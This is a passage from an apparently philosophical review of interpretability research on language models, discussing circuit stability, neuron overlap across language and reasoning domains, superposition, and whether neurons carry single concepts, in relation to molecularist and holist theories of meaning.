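Studies have produced conflicting results on stability. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) is about models that rate texts, for instance on how far one statement follows from another. When the instruction for that task was reworded, the old and new circuits in one Qwen model had 74.9% of their combined connections in common. Circuits traced from two halves of the same data have only 65–70% in common, and random circuits less than 5%, so this result is evidence of stability.

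Evidence from GPT-2 small does not show that separate modules amount to separable meanings. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that the model's circuits for subject–verb agreement fall into two groups by sentence template, with substantial overlap within each group and hardly any between them. *Certified Circuits* (2026) likewise notes that replacing examples of a concept with equivalent ones can yield a substantially different circuit.

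Many results lie in between. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, the circuits for a concept share a core of features across prompts, while their other features vary. The core features appear 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature, but the core may still not be very stable. If a random feature appeared in 1% of the circuits, a core feature would appear in only 6% to 21% of them. A graded local holist can accept a core of this kind, but a molecularist requires the same parts on every prompt.

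Some of the instability may come from the methods rather than the networks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) points out that one network can contain several circuits that each reproduce a behaviour without error, so two searches may find different circuits even if the network hasn't changed. Li and Subramani's two methods found component circuits for the same task that overlapped by only 0.23, on a scale from 0 to 1. One of these methods found circuits for two different tasks that overlapped by 0.56.

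Passing one test can also make it harder to pass another. In Li and Subramani's study, the components that recurred in at least half of a task's examples typically made up 88.6% of the circuit for a single example, but those circuits were not specific. Circuits made of neurons were much more specific, but the recurring neurons typically made up only 3.9% of them. A local holist needs evidence that the same parts are both recurrent and specific.

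Molecularists need stability, and so does anyone who accepts Peacocke's fixed families of concepts. Someone who follows Bilgrami doesn't need it, because she lets meaning vary with the conversation. She would accept different circuits for "sugar" over coffee and in a dental surgery, as long as each circuit was bounded, related and specific.

But only some kinds of instability would support a view like Bilgrami's. The circuits in GPT-2 small changed with the template even though the task stayed the same, and a new template for matching verbs to subjects doesn't change which beliefs are relevant. A researcher would have to show that the circuit for "sugar" changes when different beliefs about sugar become relevant, and stays the same when only the wording changes.

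## Do language models use different neurons for different kinds of task?

Some people with brain damage have severe language problems but can still reason logically. Neuroscientists have found largely separate networks in the human brain for language, formal reasoning (such as arithmetic and logic), reasoning about physical objects, and reasoning about other people's minds. Han and colleagues looked for the same divisions in language models. They tested six models from four families on 46 tasks. The models had between 24 and 123 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

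Eight of the tasks concern language, mainly grammar. Twenty concern formal reasoning, with nine on arithmetic, four on logic, and seven on computer code and simple algorithms. Nine are physical, such as judging whether a hollow rubber duck floats, and nine are social, such as judging how someone feels after losing a competition.

### Finding the neurons behind an addition

Each task consists of pairs of nearly identical prompts with different right answers. One arithmetic pair is "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =", with the answers 101 and 102. Han and colleagues find the neurons that matter by attribution patching, a fast approximation to activation patching:

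1. Run the model on "86 + 15 =" and record the activation of every MLP neuron at the last token, just before the answer.
2. Do the same for "86 + 16 =".
3. Calculate how much the model's preference for 101 over 102 would change if each neuron's activation rose slightly. This rate of change is the neuron's gradient.
4. Give each neuron the score (activation on the first prompt − activation on the second) × gradient.
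5. Add up each neuron's scores over all the pairs in the task, and keep the top 0.1% of neurons. That is between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons, depending on the model.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 2.0 on the first prompt and 0.5 on the second, and raising it by 1 would raise the logit difference in favour of 101 by 0.2. The neuron's score is (2.0 − 0.5) × 0.2 = 0.3, so replacing its first activation with its second should lower the logit difference by about 0.3.

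A neuron scores zero if it responds differently to 15 and 16 but doesn't affect the answer. A neuron that responds equally to every addition also scores zero, because attribution patching, like activation patching, doesn't detect parts that do the same thing for both prompts. Attribution patching also leaves out what neurons do at earlier positions in the prompt.

### Overlap and ablation

Han and colleagues measure the overlap between two tasks by dividing the number of neurons important to both by the number important to either. The overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. If each task has 2,000 important neurons, two tasks share roughly 460 of them within a domain and 120 across domains. Two random sets of that size would share only a handful, so even tasks in different domains have many important neurons in common.

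Next they tested whether the neurons for one task affect performance on another. While the model did the second task, they replaced the activations of the first task's neurons with those from the alternative prompt. They counted a pair of prompts as correct only if the model favoured the right answer to both, so guessing would score 25%. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points on average when the two tasks came from the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they didn't.

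| Domain | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Points lost within the domain | Points lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The overall figure of 25.9 mostly reflects formal reasoning, which accounts for 380 of the 580 same-domain combinations. Some formal reasoning tasks are also very similar, such as adding numbers written in digits and adding numbers written in words. If each domain counted equally, the average loss would be 19.1 points.

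Physical and social reasoning are less distinct. The difference between the two losses for social neurons is not statistically significant (p = 0.074). Ablating the neurons for other domains also lowers performance on social tasks by 3.7 points, almost half the loss from ablating social neurons. The prompt format may blur these two domains, since seven physical tasks and three social ones all present two solved examples followed by a new case.

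Han and colleagues also grouped the tasks by neuron overlap alone and compared the groups with the four domains. The match scored 0.78, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. But they set the number of groups to four in advance, so this doesn't show that the models have exactly four natural divisions. The comparison with the brain is also partly an assumption, because many of these tasks have never been tested on people in a scanner.

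### Vocabulary, GPT-2 and the choice of cut-off

Tasks in the same domain share vocabulary, such as words for objects and materials in physical prompts and words for people and feelings in social ones. To check whether this overlap explains the result, Han and colleagues regrouped the tasks by the similarity of their prompts, using four measures that ranged from shared words to overall sentence meaning. The grouping that best matched the domains scored only 0.39. Tasks in the same domain also shared more neurons than the similarity of their prompts predicted, although the difference was smallest for the measure of overall sentence meaning.

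This control matters for cognitive modularity, which is about how a model processes its input. A local holist has less reason to want it, since neuron overlap caused by the prompts' related meanings is roughly what she would expect.

GPT-2 small, used as another check, scored 77% on the language tasks but only 3% on formal, 5% on physical and 9% on social reasoning. The reasoning scores are far below chance because GPT-2 usually preferred the same answer to both prompts in a pair. Its neurons separated language from everything else but hardly separated the three kinds of reasoning. The wording of the prompts alone therefore doesn't produce the pattern in every model. But a model that can't do a task may have no neurons specialized for it, so we can't learn much from GPT-2's failure about why larger models use different neurons for different kinds of reasoning.

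The domains are fairly distinct in their most important neurons and much less so in the rest. Among the top 0.05% of neurons, the overlap within domains is 5.4 times the overlap across them, but among the top 5% the ratio falls to 1.4. Part of this decline is mathematical, since larger sets overlap more, but ablation shows a similar trend. In a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, ablating the top 5% of a task's neurons lowered performance by 43.0 points within the domain and by 16.6 points in other domains.

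The method of ablation also affects the size of the losses. Activations from the alternative prompt push the model towards the wrong answer. When Han and colleagues used average activations instead, the loss in the same Qwen model fell from 32.9 points to 8.0 within formal reasoning, and from 5.6 to 1.9 within social reasoning. Losses in other domains were only 0.6 points, so the neurons were still specific to their domains. But the model could evidently do most of the formal and social reasoning tasks without them.

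### Divisions inside a domain

Five of the eight tasks behind the language result test agreement, as in "that boy" and "those boys", so the result covers less of language than its name suggests. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues examined 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models. Their units are single numbers in the residual stream rather than MLP neurons. For each phenomenon, they selected the 1% of units whose values differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

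Phenomena involving agreement between a noun and a word like "this" shared 68.9% of their units on average. Those involving agreement between subjects and verbs shared 40.3%, and those involving agreement between words like "herself" and the names they refer back to shared 23.1%. These three kinds of agreement also shared more units with each other than with the rest of grammar. Phenomena involving quantifiers such as "every" shared few units even among themselves. These results suggest that agreement forms a cluster within language but that grammar as a whole does not.

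Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, traced circuits in five models for five tasks about linguistic form, such as grammar, and five that use language to reason or recall facts. Circuits for the two groups overlapped little, but so did circuits for different tasks about form. However, a circuit for one task about form performed other tasks about form better than it performed tasks in the other group. Circuits with few parts in common can evidently do similar work, so low overlap doesn't prove that two tasks are unrelated.

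All these researchers chose the categories in advance, but Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, used a program to find them. They recorded how strongly each neuron in three Qwen models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, responded to a varied collection of texts. The program then sorted the neurons and texts together into matching groups. A grouping fit well if neurons responded strongly to the texts in their own group and no group was tiny. The program moved each neuron to the group that most improved the fit, did the same for each text, and repeated both steps until nothing moved.

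The resulting groups match recognisable subjects such as mathematics, programming and writing. In the largest model, the average activity of 15 groups was enough to identify a text's category 82% of the time, compared with 79% for groups made by a standard clustering method. Finer groupings also matched recognisable subjects. When the number of groups in the 3-billion-parameter model was raised from ten to twenty, the single writing group split into separate groups for creative, formal and professional writing.

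Yu and colleagues call these modules decoupled, but their program had to put every neuron in exactly one group, so the groups could not overlap. They also didn't ablate any group, so their results show that different neurons respond to different subjects but not that a model could lose its mathematics neurons and still write well. With twenty groups, the average group still contains a twentieth of the model's neurons.

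### Why counting neurons can miss a division

All these comparisons concern single neurons or units, or assign each neuron to one group. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) argue in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* that two computations can be separate even if every neuron takes part in both. They distinguish three levels of modularity.

- **Unit-level:** the two computations use different neurons.
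- **Orthogonal:** the computations use different directions in the space of activations, and these directions are at right angles to each other.
- **Linear:** the computations use different directions, which need not be at right angles.

A network with two neurons is enough to show the difference. Suppose it has to keep track of two quantities, *a* for grammar and *b* for arithmetic:

neuron 1 = *a* + *b*

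neuron 2 = *a* − *b*

If *a* is 3 and *b* is 1, the activations are 4 and 2. Setting either neuron to zero damages both quantities, so the network fails the unit-level test. But half the sum of the activations is *a* and half their difference is *b*, so a researcher can erase *a* and keep *b* by changing the activations to 1 and −1. The directions for *a* and *b* are at right angles, so the network passes the orthogonal test. It looks entangled in the unit-level test only because these directions don't line up with the neurons.

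Now suppose that neuron 1 is 2*a* + *b* and neuron 2 is *a* + 2*b*. The directions for *a* and *b* are no longer at right angles, and no rotation separates the two quantities perfectly. A researcher can still recover *a* by doubling neuron 1, subtracting neuron 2 and dividing by 3, and *b* similarly, so this network passes only the linear test.

Saha and colleagues tested the idea on small recurrent networks, which process their input step by step and had learned 11 simple tasks. They looked for a double dissociation, in which removing one part harms only the first task and removing another part harms only the second. Their score for this is the smaller intended loss in performance minus the larger unintended loss, with negative results counted as zero. Earlier researchers had considered one type of these networks non-modular. On one pair of unrelated tasks, that type scored 0.00 when Saha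 and colleagues assigned neurons to tasks by how much their activity varied in each, 0.37 when they allowed rotations, and 0.47 when they allowed more general linear changes.

The method found almost no division between tasks that share their main computation, which suggests that it doesn't find divisions everywhere, despite its flexibility. In a second experiment, with networks that judged either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, the index was 0.26 for the real tasks and only 0.01 with the right answers shuffled.

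The evidence from language models is weaker. Saha and colleagues looked for separate directions for grammar and meaning in GPT-2 XL and two Pythia models. They trained their method on pairs of sentences with the same meaning but different grammar, and pairs with the same grammar but different words. They then tested whether the grammar directions were better than the meaning directions at finding sentences with matching grammar, and vice versa. They scored the results on a scale where 0 means neither set had an advantage and 1 means only the intended directions ever found the right match. In GPT-2 XL, dividing up the neurons scored 0, while general linear transformations scored 0.95 for grammar and 0.79 for meaning.

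They didn't ablate these directions, so we don't know whether GPT-2 XL relies on them, and it may not. In the motion and colour experiment with their own recurrent networks, they found single directions that predicted each property of the stimulus well, but removing either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

If Saha and colleagues are right, counting neurons can show a division but can't rule one out. Han and colleagues' positive results still stand, because unit-level modularity is the strictest of the three kinds. But social and physical reasoning may be more separate than their shared neurons suggest. Researchers could look for groups of features instead of neurons. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) groups features by the tasks that activate them and finds an organisation that is partly shared across models.

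### How the divisions form

Han and colleagues suggest that models develop separate neurons for different tasks because this stops the tasks from interfering with each other, both while the model processes a text and while it learns. Li and Li (2026), in *Pre-carved Niches*, studied how this separation begins. They trained a 410-million-parameter Pythia model from scratch twice and applied attribution patching at every early training step. Their 14 tasks covered language, physical reasoning and social reasoning, and they kept the top 1% of neurons (983) for each task.

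The most revealing pair of tasks tested agreement with regular nouns ("that boy", "those boys") and irregular ones ("that axis", "those axes"). Before training, when the model's parameters were still random, these two tasks already shared 15.3% of their neurons, about 3.6 times the baseline. Li and Li took this baseline from similar pairs of tasks that showed no special overlap. In one run, the overlap then rose to between 53% and 61% in two main jumps, at steps 18–19 and 79–80. The other run had two similar jumps at slightly different steps.

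An untrained model can't do either task, so the initial overlap must come from the prompts and the network's design rather than from learning. Some of the neuron overlap in a trained model may be an artefact of the same kind, so researchers should compare it with the overlap in an untrained copy. Ablation results are less likely to be artefacts of this kind, because an untrained model has no real ability for ablation to remove.

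Li and Li conclude that the divisions cannot originate from avoiding interference, since the divisions exist before learning. This seems too strong, because their main evidence is that two very similar tasks share neurons from the start, whereas Han and colleagues want to explain why very different tasks end up with separate neurons. The later changes are consistent with a connection to learning, since only the language tasks moved lastingly away from the baseline, and they were also the only tasks on which the model was clearly improving. The study covers only one small model and the very beginning of training, so it can't show how the divisions between kinds of reasoning arise.

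### From domains to clusters

Of the four tests for local holism, these studies bear mainly on specificity. Ablating the neurons for one kind of task harms performance on that kind much more than on others. This is good evidence for cognitive modularity in Carruthers's weaker sense, even though Li and Subramani found almost no such specificity in circuits made of whole components. There is also some evidence of stability, since when Kryvosheieva and colleagues used each half of the sentences for a phenomenon to select units, the two sets of units overlapped by 63% to 95%. The evidence on boundedness is weak because the researchers decided in advance how many neurons or units to keep.

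The main difficulty is that the social tasks belong together because they require similar reasoning, not because their words depend on one another for meaning. The tasks involve judging whether someone feels ashamed, whether she believes that a candle is in a bakery, and whether she is somebody's boss. No molecularist thinks that people must understand "ashamed" to understand "boss". Social reasoning, like language, is also far larger than a cluster such as "mass" and "force".

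One of the language tasks comes closer to what a molecularist needs. The model must complete "sapphires, and other" with "gems", and a matching prompt about sycamores with "trees". The inference from "sapphire" to "gem" could plausibly be constitutive. But Han and colleagues add up each neuron's scores over all 577 pairs in this task, so they find neurons that help the model name categories in general. To support local holism, they would have to show that the neurons linking sapphires to gems differ from those linking sycamores to trees.

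## How many neurons or features carry a single concept or fact?

Molecularists make claims about single words such as "sapphire", so testing those claims takes evidence more specific than results for a whole type of task. Researchers can get closer to that level of detail by tracing what a model does on one prompt instead of adding up scores over hundreds. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin".

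### From Dallas to Austin

To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a person would probably take two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. A model might instead have memorised the answer from a similar sentence in its training text. To find out which, Lindsey and colleagues built a substitute model in which 30 million features replace the MLP neurons. They traced the features that contributed to "Austin" and manually grouped those with related meanings. In the substitute model, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate "say a capital" features, which make the names of capitals more likely as answers. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features both lead to a group of features that makes "Austin" more likely.

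The substitute only approximates the original, so they tested these connections in Claude itself by setting each group's activations to a negative multiple of their normal values. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely unchanged. When they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features, which they had found with a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

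A researcher can therefore disturb what the model computes about Texas and leave most of what it computes about capitals intact. The disturbance is specific to something much smaller than a domain, but the experiments show this only within a single answer. The same "Texas" features may also help the model answer questions about oil or Mexico, and the experiments don't show how disturbing them would affect those answers.

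Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that operates alongside the two-step route through Texas. They say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published examples come from the successes. The Dallas circuit proves that a model can work this way, but we can't tell from it how often models do.

### The same route in neurons

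Arora and colleagues looked for the route from Dallas to Austin in the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model with about 459,000 MLP neurons. They traced each question as follows:

1. Run the model and add up the logits of the five most likely next tokens.
2. Replace the model's nonlinear operations with linear ones that give the same results on this prompt, so that contributions can be added together.
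3. Multiply each neuron's activation by its gradient to get its contribution to the total.
4. Keep the neurons that contribute at least 0.5% of the total.

The method can also detect neurons that would do the same job for any other city, because it doesn't compare two prompts. For the Dallas question it kept 257 neurons, about 0.06% of the network. Arora and colleagues then picked out 23 whose automatically written descriptions were especially meaningful, and sorted them into six groups like those in Claude. The figure of 257 is some evidence of boundedness, although a lower threshold would have kept more. Because they chose the 23 for being easy to understand, that smaller number isn't further evidence of boundedness.

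The "Dallas" group contains two neurons. One responds mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas, so neither is specific to Dallas. The model can still distinguish Dallas from Houston, perhaps by using the starting vector of the token "Dallas" or some of the 234 neurons that Arora and colleagues set aside. But the two neurons they identified with Dallas also respond to other places in Texas, and a local holist would expect related contents to share parts in this way. Switching off those neurons to remove Dallas would therefore also affect Houston.

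To test the groups, Arora and colleagues multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model answer with the capitals of other states. By adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron, they could also switch the answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas", on most of their 50 questions about state capitals. The same neuron therefore affects answers about many different states, which is evidence of stability, though only across questions with the same form.

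Grammar requires a similar number of neurons. Arora and colleagues studied subject–verb agreement in the base version of the model, with sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars have". They scored a circuit by its faithfulness, which is high if the circuit can do the task by itself:

faithfulness = (*c* − *n*) / (*m* − *n*)

Here *m* is the logit difference in the intact model, *n* is the difference when every neuron is held at its average activation, and *c* is the difference when only the circuit's neurons run normally. If *m* is 4, *n* is 0 and *c* is 3.8, faithfulness is 0.95. The second score, completeness, replaces *c* with the logit difference when everything except the circuit runs normally. This score should be close to zero, because the rest of the network shouldn't be able to do the task without the circuit. About 100 neurons were enough to control the model's choice of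 verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect scores on both.

Steering experiments assume that increasing or decreasing a part's activity strengthens or weakens the content it carries, which may not always be true. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single direction that steers a model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. He also trained two directions that each steer well for one task but, when added together, steer for an unrelated one. Directions trained to behave this way may be unusual, but Arora and colleagues chose a factor for each group, and another factor might have changed the answer in a way that didn't fit the group's label.

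### Superposition

Researchers had largely stopped using single neurons as the unit of analysis because many neurons respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, in a one-layer model with 512 MLP neurons. For several years the standard explanation was superposition, in which a network has more features than neurons, so the features share neurons.

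Three features can share two neurons if their directions are 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, reading the activations along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so a network that ignores negative values recovers the correct strengths. If the first two features are both present at strength 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and each feature appears at half its true strength. The arrangement works well only if the features rarely occur together. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a feature stored this way is useful to the extent that the network can read it back despite interference from the others.

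Superposition would be a problem for local holism. Features can share neurons most safely when they rarely occur together, and such features are often unrelated. Damage to neurons that represent squirrels might then affect what the model computes about the Colosseum. This wouldn't support global holism about meaning either, because the two contents would interfere without any inference connecting them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis.

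### What a neuron adds

Shone and Dunlap (2026) argue in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that neurons look more muddled than they are because researchers have mostly studied what makes them fire. Shone and Dunlap instead studied what neurons contribute. A neuron always adds the same vector, scaled up or down, so translating that vector into words shows what the neuron does.

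For the translation, Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) developed it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to find the concepts that a model is ready to put into words. Roughly, the lens estimates how a small change to the stream at one layer affects the model's later output, averaged over many positions in many texts. Researchers can use it to list the words that a neuron's vector makes more likely. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some positions contribute very noisy values that corrupt the average, so the list can be wrong. Shone and Dunlap also tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers.

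One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct adds "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron seems to mix two unrelated subjects if it is judged only by what activates it. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

This is good evidence against the picture of neurons as arbitrary mixtures. But the example also shows that a single output can have more than one meaning. The program and the evangelist share only a name, so the neuron seems to correspond to a word rather than to what the word stands for. Someone interested in meaning might therefore count two contents here, even though someone interested in predicting tokens would count one.

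Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Researchers can therefore compare neurons from different layers to see whether they represent related things.

The finding about facts bears most directly on local holism. Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. So a fact seems to be spread over many neurons for related concepts. The authorship of the fourth Gospel, for example, might depend on neurons for apostles, books of the Bible and the name "John", but not on neurons for squirrels. If each fact had its own neuron, changing that neuron would be enough, and if models scattered facts arbitrarily, the neurons involved would represent unrelated things.

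The finding passes the relatedness test if relatedness includes belonging to the same subject as well as being connected by inference. It does less well on boundedness, because molecularists want only a few parts to matter, and Shone and Dunlap found that many do. A graded local holist can accept many parts if they are a small share of the network.

She also needs to know what else changes when the fact is lost. If related facts share neurons, changing those neurons should damage the related facts and leave distant ones intact. That would be stronger evidence for local holism than the neurons' labels, which show only that contents are similar, not that they depend on each other.

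### Are neurons the right units?

The most ambitious defence of neurons as interpretable units is Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published in October 2026 by the interpretability company Goodfire. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata calls these its two poles. In a preliminary study of the open model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

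Cammarata thinks that most of the remaining mixtures come from "recursive generalization", in which a neuron extends during training from its original job to nearby ones. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata admits that the percentages depend on how many weak activations one counts and on what counts as one job. For a local holist this matters less than it might seem, because a neuron with several related jobs already groups related contents together.

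The essay also tests superposition against image models. If networks mix unrelated things in one neuron when they lack capacity, smaller networks should have more of these mixed neurons. Cammarata trained improved versions of an older image model across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that smaller versions had coarser neurons instead. One neuron in a smaller network might respond to many kinds of car, while a larger network had a neuron for each kind.

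But Bricken and colleagues show with a small calculation that unrelated contents can share a neuron even without superposition. Suppose a network has one neuron, which is either on or off, and must predict one of four equally likely tokens, A, B, C or D. Each token follows its own distinctive kind of text. If the neuron turns on only before A, the network predicts A perfectly and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time. Its average loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are, is ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron turns on before both A and B, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training therefore favours the shared neuron, even if A and B are unrelated. We have to examine the neurons in real models to find out whether they combine related or unrelated things.

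In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) examined the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, each MLP block consists of many small networks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the selected experts, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They then traced which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped the cases into roles. Most neurons had a single role or one that mattered far more than the rest. Some were mixed, and one neuron for Colorado has a rare second role involving "Tornado", which is similar in spelling but not in meaning.

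Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write a description of each neuron. Using these descriptions, another model could distinguish text that activates a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In a stricter test, they replaced a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description, which undid 73% of the restorable damage from ablating it. The 95% figure is less informative about meaning, because random text is easy to rule out. The description "about Colorado" could pass the first test even if the neuron responded just as strongly to Utah. To find out whether a neuron represents one concept or a family of them, we need to compare its responses to closely related concepts.

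The sparsity result came from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, again allowing a 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needs for each token is about 20 times as high. This number rose with model size in all four families of dense models, which don't divide their MLP blocks into experts.

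| Model family | Range of parameters | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The model that Tigges and colleagues tested also looks less sparse when all its active neurons are counted. By their count, their rule keeps 7.8% of the active neurons, but this omits an expert that is always active, which they left untouched. Including that expert raises the share to about 18%. If all the active neurons are ranked together, the model needs 12% of them. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that neurons look selective largely because the router has already sorted the tokens.

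These results are consistent with the claim that most neurons have one main job, since a network could need a great many neurons that each do one thing. Cammarata's observation about cars suggests that the number might rise if a larger model replaces one coarse neuron with several specific ones, because more neurons may then be involved in handling the same sentence. The 286,000 neurons also support everything the model does at that token, including grammar, style and topic, so 286,000 isn't the number of neurons that carry a single concept.

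The measurement is therefore only weak evidence against boundedness, but low average loss isn't strong evidence for it either, because rare facts contribute little to the average. A model could lose many of them and stay within the 2.9% limit. The choice of text also matters more generally, as testingthewaters (2026) argues in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to the two Goodfire pieces.

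### Facts and meanings

Stability is the hardest property to test for single contents, because most of these experiments use one kind of question. A molecularist would want to find the same "Texas" neurons when the model discusses cattle, oil or the Alamo. The recurring "say a capital" neuron is some evidence of stability, but Li and Subramani's neuron circuits varied greatly from one example to the next, which suggests that such neurons may be exceptions.

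Even if the neurons were stable, molecularists would face a further problem, because nearly all the examples, like the location of Dallas, are facts about the world. People can disagree about such facts and still mean the same thing by their words. Many biblical scholars, for example, doubt that the apostle John wrote the fourth Gospel, but they mean the same thing by "Gospel" as people who believe he did. A model might likewise store related beliefs close together without those beliefs determining what any word means.

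The "capital" neurons come closer to meaning, since someone who didn't connect "capital" with the seat of a government would hardly understand the word. But the experiments test whether the model can name a particular state's capital, and someone who understands the word can fail to do that.

One of Cammarata's examples is a better candidate. A neuron that first detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself". Anyone who understands "diy" presumably knows that it means "do it yourself", so the link between the two expressions could well be constitutive. But "iy" has no meaning of its own, so the neuron's earlier change, from "iy" to "diy", followed spelling rather than meaning.

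## Do different tasks share the same circuit components?

The neurons that help a model answer a question about Texas may also help it with unrelated tasks. If so, disturbing them will affect other contents too, and the evidence fails the specificity test. Such sharing might also be a sign of global holism, if contents that rely on the same parts must rely on each other. Whether they do depends on what the shared parts do.

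### Copying a name, copying a colour

The first clear demonstration that two different tasks can share most of a circuit is now three years old. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, studied GPT-2 Medium, a tiny model by current standards. Their first task, indirect object identification, is the one in which John gives a bottle of milk to Mary and the model has to supply "Mary". In the second, the prompt lists three coloured objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks what colour the pencil is. The model goes through similar steps in both:

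| Step | Names | Colours |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a repetition | "John" occurs twice | "Pencil" occurs in the list and in the question |
| Pass on a signal | Inhibition heads mark "John" as a name to ignore | Content gatherer heads pass on which object the question is about |
| Copy the answer | Mover heads copy the other name, "Mary" | Mover heads copy "blue" |

Merullo and colleagues kept the most important 2% of heads for each task. Together, the two circuits contained 32 different heads and shared 25 of them, or 78%. Of the other seven, six perform the middle step in one of the two tasks, and one lowers the score of the repeated name.

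Merullo and colleagues also tested whether the heads do the same job in both tasks. GPT-2 Medium answered only 49.6% of the colour questions correctly, partly because its inhibition heads spread their attention over all three colours. When the researchers forced these heads, and the head that lowers scores, to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%. The rise alone is not very surprising, since the intervention in effect marked which colours to reject. The change in the mover heads is more informative, because they then attended less to the wrong colours, just as they ignore "John" in the name task.

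The 78% figure isn't typical, because they chose the colour task for its resemblance to the name task. They also traced a circuit for completing a range of years, as in a war that lasted from 1732 to 17-something. Of its 18 components, only 3 belonged to the name circuit and 4 to the colour circuit. A circuit for naming capital cities shared 4 of its 16 components with both the name and colour circuits. All four were mover heads, so the same heads help to copy "Mary", "blue" and "Paris".

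### Six tasks and two kinds of unit

Merullo and colleagues left MLP blocks out of the name and colour circuits. Li and Subramani included them, and also asked whether a shared part matters because two tasks have something in common or because every task needs it. Their six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, the name task, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and easy and hard science exam questions. They tested five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, as follows:

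1. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, score every unit and keep the top 10%. These units are the example's circuit.
2. Keep the units that appear in at least half of those circuits. These are the task's circuit.
3. Set the activations of one task's circuit to zero, and measure accuracy on new examples of all six tasks.

They scored units in two ways. One, EAP-IG, is a form of attribution patching that averages the gradient over several steps between the two prompts. The other, RelP, calculates the gradient with modified rules meant to share out credit more accurately between layers. Li and Subramani then defined two measures:

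reuse = the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit

specificity gap = accuracy lost on a task from ablating its own circuit − average accuracy lost on that task from ablating each of the other five circuits

Suppose the circuit for one addition example has 70 components, and 62 of them are also in the addition task's circuit. Reuse for that example is 62/70, or about 89%. If ablating the addition circuit lowers the addition score by 60 points, and ablating the other tasks' circuits lowers it by 58 on average, the specificity gap is 2 points. The table shows the median reuse and the average gap.

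| Unit | Method | Reuse | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Components | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
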